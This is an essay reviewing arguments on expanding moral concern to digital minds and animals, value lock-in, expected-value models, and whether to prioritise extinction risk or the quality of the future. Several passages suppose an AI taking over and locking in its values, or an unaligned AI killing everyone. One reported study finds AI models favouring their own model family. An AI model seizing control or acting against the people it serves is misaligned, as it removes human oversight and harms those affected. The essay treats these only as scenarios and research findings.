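### Value lock-in

A narrow moral circle is less of a worry for the far future if later generations can widen it. Value lock-in, a point after which society's governing values become very hard to change, would prevent this. Anthis and Paez give the example of an AI becoming society's main decision-maker. Brian Tomasik, in Utilitarian Essays' *values spreading*, describes two ways lock-in could happen. A single power could come to control everything and build in mechanisms to preserve its goals. Or, if civilisation spread through space, distant regions could each preserve their own values, with none able to take over the others.

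Anthis and Paez think that altering the direction of moral change may do much more good than speeding it up, because moral circle expansion is not inevitable. Technology tends to advance steadily unless there is a catastrophe, so working on it mostly brings forward what would have happened anyway. Social progress goes up and down, so advocates may be able to change where it ends up.

They add that greater speed can change the direction, for instance by affecting which values society holds when lock-in happens. Suppose that society would include digital minds in 2200 without a campaign and in 2150 with one. If values always remain open to change, the campaign spares digital minds 50 years of exclusion. But if an AI takes over in 2170 and preserves the values of that year, the campaign determines whether digital minds are permanently included or excluded.

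In the same example, the campaign would be too late to matter if lock-in happened in 2060. Such an early date also weakens the hope that concern for farmed animals will gradually extend to digital minds over centuries. The sooner one expects lock-in, the stronger the case for raising the question of digital minds directly, and with whoever will be in charge then. Anthis and Paez say it is particularly important for "relevant decision-makers" to consider all sentient beings before artificial general intelligence takes off. Persuading these decision-makers is a much narrower task than changing the values of a whole society.

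If an AI were making the decisions, its treatment of other beings would matter as well. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) tested whether five AI models behave as if they had regard for other models' welfare. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the most regard overall. For example, it was the most likely to support a subagent (a model working under its direction) that expressed distress. But Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more regard for models of their own family than for others, much as people favour their ingroup. The researchers measured only behaviour and could not tell whether any concern for welfare motivated it.

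Without lock-in, advocates' influence may fade. In *Arguments for and against moral advocacy*, Tobias Baumann considers the objection that values, like an ecosystem, return to an equilibrium after a disturbance. His main reply is that even if values later drift back, advocacy can still matter if it produces people who shape pivotal events, such as the development of advanced AI. That reply also assumes that a few moments have lasting effects. The long-term case for moral advocacy is therefore much stronger if something like lock-in will happen, and late enough for advocates to influence values beforehand.

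### Would people widen the circle anyway?

In *Against moral advocacy* (2013), the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks that changing society's long-term values would not be a particularly desirable goal even if it were possible. One of his objections is that rival advocates cancel each other out. Another is that people's values change as they reflect, and he expects reflection to bring those values closer together because human values do not vary much. On this view, people in the future, with far more time and knowledge, will work out for themselves which beings matter. An advocate today would at most speed up a conclusion they would reach anyway.

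Tomasik had already answered a similar objection in the essay Christiano was responding to. Organisms that misunderstand the world tend not to survive, which creates constant pressure towards intelligence and accurate beliefs. Tomasik sees no similar pressure towards the values he cares about. A civilisation with bad physics could not build a working starship, but one that mistreated its digital workers might do very well. This shows that nothing external forces people towards good values, but it does not fully answer Christiano's argument, which relies on what humans already have in common.

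People often adopt the values they meet first or those of someone they respect, and Baumann observes in an essay that what they endorse after reflection depends heavily on this history. If so, reflection would develop the values people start with, and may never correct them if they leave out digital minds. Anthis has also said, separately from the paper, that humanity's descendants are unlikely to discover a correct morality even if there is one.

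Forethought examines in the most detail whether, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and be motivated to bring it about. It thinks this is unlikely, even with the help of superintelligent AI.

People today agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but this may be because such things are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of them, people will have to decide what they ultimately want, and they may disagree. Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who start at the same spot will still be close together after each walks 10 metres, but they could be very far apart after 100 miles. AI advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning, but people might choose advisers who share their outlook, as politicians do, or ignore advice they find repellent.

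Greater wealth might not make people much more altruistic either. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires could draw about $800 billion a year from their fortunes without reducing them. They give away around $50 billion, or 6 per cent.

Forethought's main argument takes the form of a dilemma:

- If there are objective moral truths, they will probably strike most people as strange or even alien. People might learn them and not act on them, or avoid learning them in the first place.
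- If there are no such truths, there is little reason for people with different starting points to end up with the same values. Even two utilitarians would have to agree on what happiness is, what kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best.

This is a good argument against expecting everyone to agree on the best possible future, but Anthis and Paez need only that society not ignore any group of sentient beings. Two utilitarians who disagree about which experiences are best can still agree that nobody should torture digital workers. Forethought's doubts about convergence therefore do not show that reflection would leave the moral circle narrow. Its point about beings who cannot speak up for themselves is more relevant, because their silence could keep people from reflecting on the matter at all.

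Forethought also thinks that a good future may not require most people to agree. If a minority cares about digital minds and it costs little to treat them well, the minority could pay everyone else to do so. Baumann similarly notes that basic welfare laws prevent much of the suffering farmed animals would otherwise endure, even though most people care only weakly about these animals. Advocates may therefore need to persuade far fewer people than the phrase "humanity's moral circle" suggests. However, such bargains require the minority to have something to offer. If only a few people hold power, perhaps none of them will care about digital minds.

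### A small chance of a terrible future

Anthis and Paez use a thought experiment to argue that even an unlikely dystopia deserves a great deal of attention. In it, you choose whether to create a new world of beings like us. If you do, there is a 99 per cent chance that every life in it will be far better than the happiest human life so far, and a 1 per cent chance that every life will be far worse than the most miserable one. Many people would accept the gamble. Anthis and Paez then describe the bad outcome more vividly, as feeling much worse than being constantly burned alive while watching the torture of everyone you love.

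The paper does not put the choice into a formula, but it is easy to do. Let the utopia have a value of 1, let the dystopia be w times as bad as the utopia is good, and let declining have a value of 0. The expected value of creating the world is then:

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × w

If the two outcomes are equally extreme, w is 1 and the result is 0.98, almost as good as a certain utopia. The result falls to zero when w is 99 and is negative above that. Anthis and Paez suggest estimating one's own w by asking how many days of bliss would make up for one day of constant torture. Someone who thinks that even 100 days would not be enough has a w above 100 and should probably decline. They add that some people would accept only a 0.1 or 0.01 per cent risk of dystopia, which corresponds to a w of about 1,000 or 10,000.

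Moral uncertainty extends the argument to people who think that w is small. Suppose that someone is 90 per cent confident that w is 1 and gives 10 per cent credence to a view on which it is 1,000. On the second view, creating the world has a value of 0.99 − 10, or −9.01. Weighting each theory by its credence, as MacAskill and Ord recommend, gives:

0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × (−9.01) = −0.019

So this person should decline, despite being fairly sure that the gamble is excellent. But the expected value is only just negative. If their credence in the second view were 9 per cent, the expected value would be about +0.08 and they should accept.

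The calculation also assumes that both theories assign the same value to the utopia and disagree only about how bad the dystopia is. One could equally assume that they agree about the dystopia, and that the second theory gives the utopia a thousandth of the value that the first one does. The ratio w is still 1,000 on the second theory, but the answer is very different:

| What the two theories agree on | Value if w = 1 | Value if w = 1,000 | Expected value at 90:10 |
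|---|---|---|---|
| The utopia is worth 1 | 0.98 | −9.01 | −0.019 |
| The dystopia is worth −1 | 0.98 | −0.009 | 0.881 |

Neither choice of scale is obviously right. The choice makes an even bigger difference for a theory on which happiness has no value. If both theories have to agree about the value of the utopia, no w is large enough to represent that theory. If they have to agree about the dystopia, a 10 per cent credence in the theory takes only 0.001 off the total. Anthis and Paez say that people should discount their optimism to the extent that they find such views credible, but the size of the discount depends almost entirely on how one compares the theories.

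The 1 per cent is also part of the story, not an estimate of how likely a dystopia is. Anthis and Paez also consider that future happiness could be far better than anyone can now imagine, which would lower w. They think it at least as likely that future suffering could be far worse than anyone can imagine.

Even so, people who accept the gamble still have a reason to improve its odds. Shifting half of the 1 per cent chance of dystopia to utopia adds 0.005 × (1 + w) to the expected value. The gain is only 0.01 if w is 1, but if w is 99 it is about 0.5, which is half the value of a certain utopia.

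## Whether widening moral concern should come before reducing extinction risk

Anthis and Paez call for moral circle expansion to be a priority, but their paper hardly compares it with other ways of improving the far future. That comparison matters because a promising strategy may still not deserve to come first. Anthis had attempted such a comparison in a 2018 essay, which weighs moral circle expansion against AI alignment, the effort to make an advanced AI behave as its designers intend. Anthis used alignment for the comparison because it was probably effective altruists' favourite way of reducing extinction risk.

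Alignment and extinction prevention only partly overlap. An unaligned AI might kill everyone and leave the universe empty, or it might go on to create vast numbers of sentient workers to pursue its own goal. Anthis acknowledges the second possibility but mostly leaves it out to keep the comparison simple. This favours moral circle expansion, because in that scenario alignment would prevent astronomical suffering as well as extinction.

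### More people or better lives

Anthis divides threats to the far future into population risks, which affect how many individuals will exist, and quality risks, which affect how good their lives will be. Extinction is the most extreme population risk. *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (Anthis, 2022) defines the value of the long-term future as the quality of each individual's existence, summed over all individuals and all times. Extra individuals add little value if the average quality is close to zero, and make the future worse if it is below zero.

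Suppose that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving. Let v be the expected value of the future if it does, on a scale from −1 to 1, with extinction at 0. The expected value overall is 0.8 × v. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.01 × v, while raising v by 0.01 adds 0.008:

| Expected value of a future with humanity (v) | Gain from one more point of survival | Gain from raising v by 0.01 |
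|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| −0.1 | −0.001 | 0.008 |

Someone who expects a wonderful future should be roughly indifferent between reducing extinction risk and improving the quality of the future, while someone who expects a mediocre one should strongly prefer improving its quality. But these conclusions rest on the table's assumption that the two improvements are equally hard to achieve, and nobody knows whether they are.

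In the 2018 essay, Anthis also argues that quality risks cover a wider range of outcomes. Preventing extinction changes the outcome from nothing to whatever future follows, whereas changing values could change it from the worst future to the best. If the worst is as bad as the best is good, the range from worst to best is twice as large as the range from nothing to best. Anthis gives this little weight because causes often differ by factors of ten or a thousand. A wider range also doesn't mean that an advocate can move the outcome further within it.

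Neglectedness is more important to Anthis's case. In 2018, Anthis knew of only one effective altruist organisation, Sentience Institute, that explicitly aimed to expand the moral circle for the sake of the far future, while several worked on alignment. But if farmed animal charities count as working on moral circle expansion, it was the better funded of the two. Animal Charity Evaluators and the charities it rated highest had a combined budget of around $7.5 million in 2016, compared with an estimated $6.6 million for all alignment work. These figures are now ten years old, and Anthis noted even then that alignment budgets seemed to be growing faster.

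A better argument that moral circle expansion will stay neglected is that people have a selfish reason to fund alignment, because an AI that ignores its designers could kill them. They have no such reason to protect digital minds. Alignment should therefore attract money as the danger becomes obvious, but work to protect digital minds may not.

Anthis concedes that technical research is probably easier than social change, and calls this the strongest argument for working on alignment. Alignment may also be more durable, because the work is finished once an AI is reliably aligned, whereas later generations can undo moral progress unless something locks it in. But Anthis adds that moral advocacy could more easily have a partial effect if advanced AI arrives too soon for researchers to solve alignment.

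These judgements rest largely on intuition, as Anthis acknowledges. The essay lists traits that might bias people towards each cause. Meat eaters and science fiction fans may lean towards alignment, and vegans and admirers of social movements towards moral circle expansion. Anthis at first favoured alignment, but reconsidered partly because the traits that might bias people towards it described Anthis better.

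### Would humanity's survival be good?

The table above shows how much depends on v, which Anthis revisited in a 2022 essay. The essay lists six arguments that human expansion into space would be good, six that it would be bad, and eleven that could count either way. Anthis scored each argument by how strongly it seemed to point in either direction, then combined the scores by several methods, sometimes using other people's estimates. The total was highly negative around 30 per cent of the time, weakly negative 40 per cent, weakly positive 30 per cent, and almost never highly positive.

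These figures describe how often different ways of combining subjective scores gave each answer, so they do not imply a 30 per cent chance of a terrible future. The arguments also overlap, so the same evidence can count twice, and Anthis advises taking all such estimates with "golf balls of salt". The exercise is hardly a measurement, but it shows that a thoughtful person can doubt that survival would be very good.

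Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They first imagine today's humans, farmed animals and wild animals spreading through space. Their model gives this future a positive value if each being's welfare is weighted by its number of neurons, but a negative value if it is weighted by the square root of that number. The square root gives relatively more weight to small animals such as insects and fish, which vastly outnumber larger ones.

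Brauner and Grosse-Holz's main argument depends on what future people will want. Future people could share the values that present people would hold after careful reflection, care about unrelated things, or want exactly the opposite. Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider the last by far the least likely. Many people want others to be happy, and few want suffering for its own sake, so future societies will probably devote more resources to creating happy minds than miserable ones. Harm would mostly be a side effect, as in factory farming. They admit that such side effects could be devastating, but think that even a little concern for digital workers could prevent much of this harm.

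Anthis and Paez also point out that if humans went extinct, aliens, an uncontrolled AI or some later species on Earth might colonise the universe instead, perhaps with worse values. So even a pessimist about humanity might prefer that it survive.

In a 2021 reply, Anthony DiGiovanni states the condition precisely. Suppose that human colonisation of space would be bad, that others would colonise it with probability p if humans died out, and that their colonisation would be x times as bad. Human survival is then the lesser evil only if x × p is greater than 1. If p is 25 per cent, their colonisation would have to be more than four times as bad. DiGiovanni doubts that the evidence supports such a claim about beings nobody has observed.

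DiGiovanni also disputes how Brauner and Grosse-Holz weigh happiness against suffering. If enough happiness can outweigh any suffering, a world with a huge population in constant agony could be better than a world of very happy people, provided the first world also contained enough people whose lives were barely worth living. DiGiovanni finds this harder to accept than giving extreme suffering special weight. Many people also think a good life needs freedom, knowledge and real relationships as well as pleasure, whereas agony is bad on its own. On that view, bad futures are easier to produce than good ones, even if nobody aims for a bad one.

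Neither DiGiovanni nor Anthis concludes that anyone should try to bring about extinction. DiGiovanni gives several reasons against it, including moral uncertainty and the importance of cooperating with people who hold other values. The practical disagreement is about where to put extra effort. Even if Brauner and Grosse-Holz are right that reducing extinction risk is good, improving the quality of the future could do more good.

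The two sides nearly agree about option value, the idea that humanity should survive so that wiser descendants can decide what to do. Anthis calls the argument circular because it assumes that the descendants will decide well. Brauner and Grosse-Holz observe that people wise enough to refrain from colonising space would probably have colonised it fairly well anyway, while cruel or indifferent rulers would not refrain. When they modelled a future whose value probably lay between −0.9 and 0.9, the option was worth only 0.07.

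### How many minds can an advocate change?

Tomasik offered a way to compare the two kinds of work in a 2013 essay on the website Reducing Suffering. The example concerns support for "utilitronium", matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible, rather than the moral circle. Its logic applies to any value that few people hold. The symbols are:

- N is the number of people competing to shape the future, and U is the number of them who support utilitronium.
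- P is the probability that humans colonise space.
- X is the percentage by which a project to prevent extinction would raise P.
- Y is the percentage by which a project to spread values would raise U.
- E is the value of a future without utilitronium, where a universe full of it is worth 1 and an empty universe is worth 0.

Each person has an equal chance of deciding the outcome, so supporters get their way with probability U/N. When U is much smaller than N, the value of each project is roughly:

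Preventing extinction: X% × P × (U/N + E)

Spreading values: Y% × P × U/N

Dividing the first by the second gives:

(X/Y) × (1 + E/(U/N))

A ratio above 1 favours preventing extinction. In Tomasik's example, U/N is 10⁻⁵ and E is 10⁻⁴, so the second factor is 1 + 10 and the ratio is 11X/Y. Tomasik suggests that a multi-million-dollar organisation would be lucky to achieve an X of 0.1 per cent, but could plausibly achieve a Y of 1, 5 or 10 per cent. With X at 0.1 per cent, a Y of 1 per cent gives a ratio of 1.1, which makes preventing extinction slightly better. A Y of 5 per cent gives 0.22, which makes spreading values more than four times as good.

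So the answer turns on Y, for which there is no good evidence. A Y of 5 per cent sounds modest, since with N at 500 million there are only 5,000 supporters and the project needs 250 more. But in a footnote Tomasik says that U/N is really the share of supporters in the far future. What counts is the part of the gain that lasts:

| Increase in supporters now | Ratio if the whole increase lasts | Ratio if a tenth of it lasts |
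|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 | 11 |
| 5% | 0.22 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 1.1 |

Whether gains in moral concern last depends on how values change. *The hidden complexity of “moral circles”* compares changes in values to a random walk, in which each step is equally likely to go up or down. On average, later steps do not cancel a head start, so early advocacy keeps its expected effect even if values remain unstable. The effect disappears if values return to a fixed level, which Anthis calls "rubber banding". Anthis adds that change can also spread, as when one peace deal inspires others.

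Michael Dickens, who came to prefer work on extinction risk, saw no obvious flaw in Tomasik's mathematics but objected that the inputs come from the reader's intuitions, with little evidence about what people value now or how easily those values change. The table supports this objection, because ordinary guesses produce ratios that differ by a factor of a hundred.

Another problem with applying the model to the moral circle is that a group of 5,000 is much easier to double than a group of 50 million. Concern for farmed animals already has millions of supporters, so less familiar causes, such as concern for digital minds, rank higher under the model. Baumann likewise suggests that advocates may do more good by promoting neglected values than common ones. The model also rests on the assumption that E is positive. For someone who expects most futures to contain more suffering than happiness,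 E is negative, and preventing extinction could do harm.

### Do rival advocates cancel each other out?

Christiano had a more basic objection to moral advocacy. As Baumann explains it, spreading values is often a zero-sum game, because each group's campaign provokes or offsets another's. Suppose two groups with opposed values each spend a million dollars on persuasion and end up where they started. Both would have done better to spend the money on something they both want, such as preventing extinction. But each has a reason to keep campaigning as long as the other might do so, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

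Tomasik came to find much of this persuasive, and in a note at the top of the 2013 essay now disowns it insofar as it encourages people to defect in such dilemmas. But Tomasik still defends using arguments and thought experiments to help people discover what they care about, and objects to pure self-promotion. Dickens also raised the zero-sum problem, as a matter of overconfidence. Someone who joins such a contest is betting that their values are better than their rivals', and the rivals are making the same bet.

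Baumann replies that altruistic values are almost never exact opposites. Nobody wants to minimise everyone's welfare, and most people who don't care about animals lose little if others do. Anthis similarly argues from experience that people may hold their religion or their family's welfare as deep values, but hardly anyone is attached to a small moral circle. Most seem content to widen it when someone raises the subject.

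This is convincing for dogs and chickens in the abstract, but less so when including a group would demand sacrifices or seem strange. Anthis expects more resistance to including insects, and still more to including simple computer programs. Baumann wrote that no movement had formed to oppose concern for other species. Opposition to concern for AI has already begun, with Suleyman's attack on model welfare and the Kentucky bill. Many people find the reasons behind both sensible, so a campaign for digital minds may well face organised opposition.

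### Whose moral circle matters for AI

Gregory Lewis raised two objections to the 2018 essay that apply even if its moral aims are right. Lewis had offered Sentience Institute $1,000 if Anthis published the essay, though he did not necessarily agree with it. One objection is that a good outcome does not require wide moral concern among AI designers, since an AI built by people who care nothing for animals might still learn values well enough to avoid repeating their mistake. Lewis mocks the idea that only morally spotless designers can produce a good AI as "AI immaculate conception". He adds that wide moral concern is not sufficient either, because designers who care about every sentient being might be selfish or naive in other ways, or might lose control in an arms race.

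Lewis also objects that farmed animal advocacy is a poorly targeted way to prevent an AI dystopia. If the attitudes of AI designers are what matter, Lewis argues, it would make more sense to influence them directly, for example by opening a petting zoo at the AI company DeepMind, than to campaign against factory farming. Lewis would include moral circle expansion in an ideal portfolio of work on the far future, but only as a fairly minor part.

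Anthis replied that farmed animals resemble the likely victims of a future dystopia because both are vast in number and ignored by most of society. Approaching AI researchers directly could provoke a backlash, and it would be hard to move their views far from those of the people around them. Anthis considered campaigning for digital minds one of the better alternatives to farmed animal work, but thought a new organisation would struggle to gain support for it.

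The reply does not answer the objection about necessity and sufficiency, and it concedes much of the other objection. Digital minds are more neglected than farmed animals, and they are closer to the victims of an AI dystopia because they may be those victims. Farmed animals had the advantage only in that support for digital minds was harder to gain. That difficulty has probably shrunk, because Sentience Institute itself has since taken up artificial sentience, and politicians and AI companies now argue about the subject in public.

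*The hidden complexity of "moral circles"* examines whose moral concern matters. Present attitudes help beings in the far future only if they affect the attitudes, and then the behaviour, of whoever makes decisions then. Those decision-makers could be ordinary people in a democracy, a small elite, or AI systems. AI developers could matter more than other people if they succeed at alignment and build their own values into an AI. If alignment fails, their values may affect little beyond some design choices. According to the essay, developers probably won't have an outsize influence, and targeting them could backfire. It recommends reporting the attitudes of influential groups separately from those of the general public, which would at least show whether advocates are reaching those groups.

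Broad campaigns can backfire too. If left-wing voters visibly gave up meat, some right-wing voters might eat more of it to show their political loyalty. People might also come to care about a being but misunderstand what is good for it. For example, someone who thinks any life is better than none could support factory farming for the chickens' sake. With AI, a faulty training process might reverse the values it was meant to instil, so that a system taught to care about animals became hostile to them.

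The beings that advocates bring into the moral circle may therefore gain little, or even suffer more. *Why I'm skeptical of moral circle expansion as a cause area* gives the extreme example of a sadist who takes an interest in every sentient being in order to hurt it. A more realistic worry in the same essay is that the values most likely to spread are those of people who treat life as sacred and want to create as much of it as possible. They might take wild animals to other planets, which would spread hunger and disease. In *Moral Circle Expansion Might Increase Future Suffering*, Vinding still expects moral circle expansion to be beneficial, but thinks it safer to deepen concern for suffering at the same time.

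### If alignment succeeds

An AI that does what its designers intend will protect digital minds only if the designers intend it to, or if it answers to people who care about those minds. Anthis makes this point about AI aligned with human interests, which might protect other beings only as far as humans care about them. Forethought raised doubts in 2025 about whether moral views will converge, which is a reason not to count on people correcting this later. So alignment might prevent human extinction and still leave humanity with a narrow moral circle.

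This is a good argument for working on values as well as alignment, but not for broad advocacy in particular. Many of the relevant decisions are specific. *The hidden complexity of “moral circles”* asks whether developers who question an AI about the future it would create should ask about animals and digital minds as well as humans. It also asks whether AI assistants should refuse users' requests to harm such beings. A few people at each company can settle these questions. Anthropic's constitution for Claude already addresses AI welfare, and Cassel and colleagues have begun to test how models treat one another. This kind of work can go ahead before concern about chickens spreads through society.

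Broad advocacy becomes more important if AI systems take their values from the public. The AI researcher Stuart Russell has proposed building machines that aim to satisfy human preferences. Animals would then count only as far as people care about them. A system that learned from everyone's preferences would inherit everyone's moral circle, so persuading its designers would not be enough. Public opinion also limits what companies and legislators can do. But if value lock-in is near, advocates who can influence what developers train their models to value should probably do that first.
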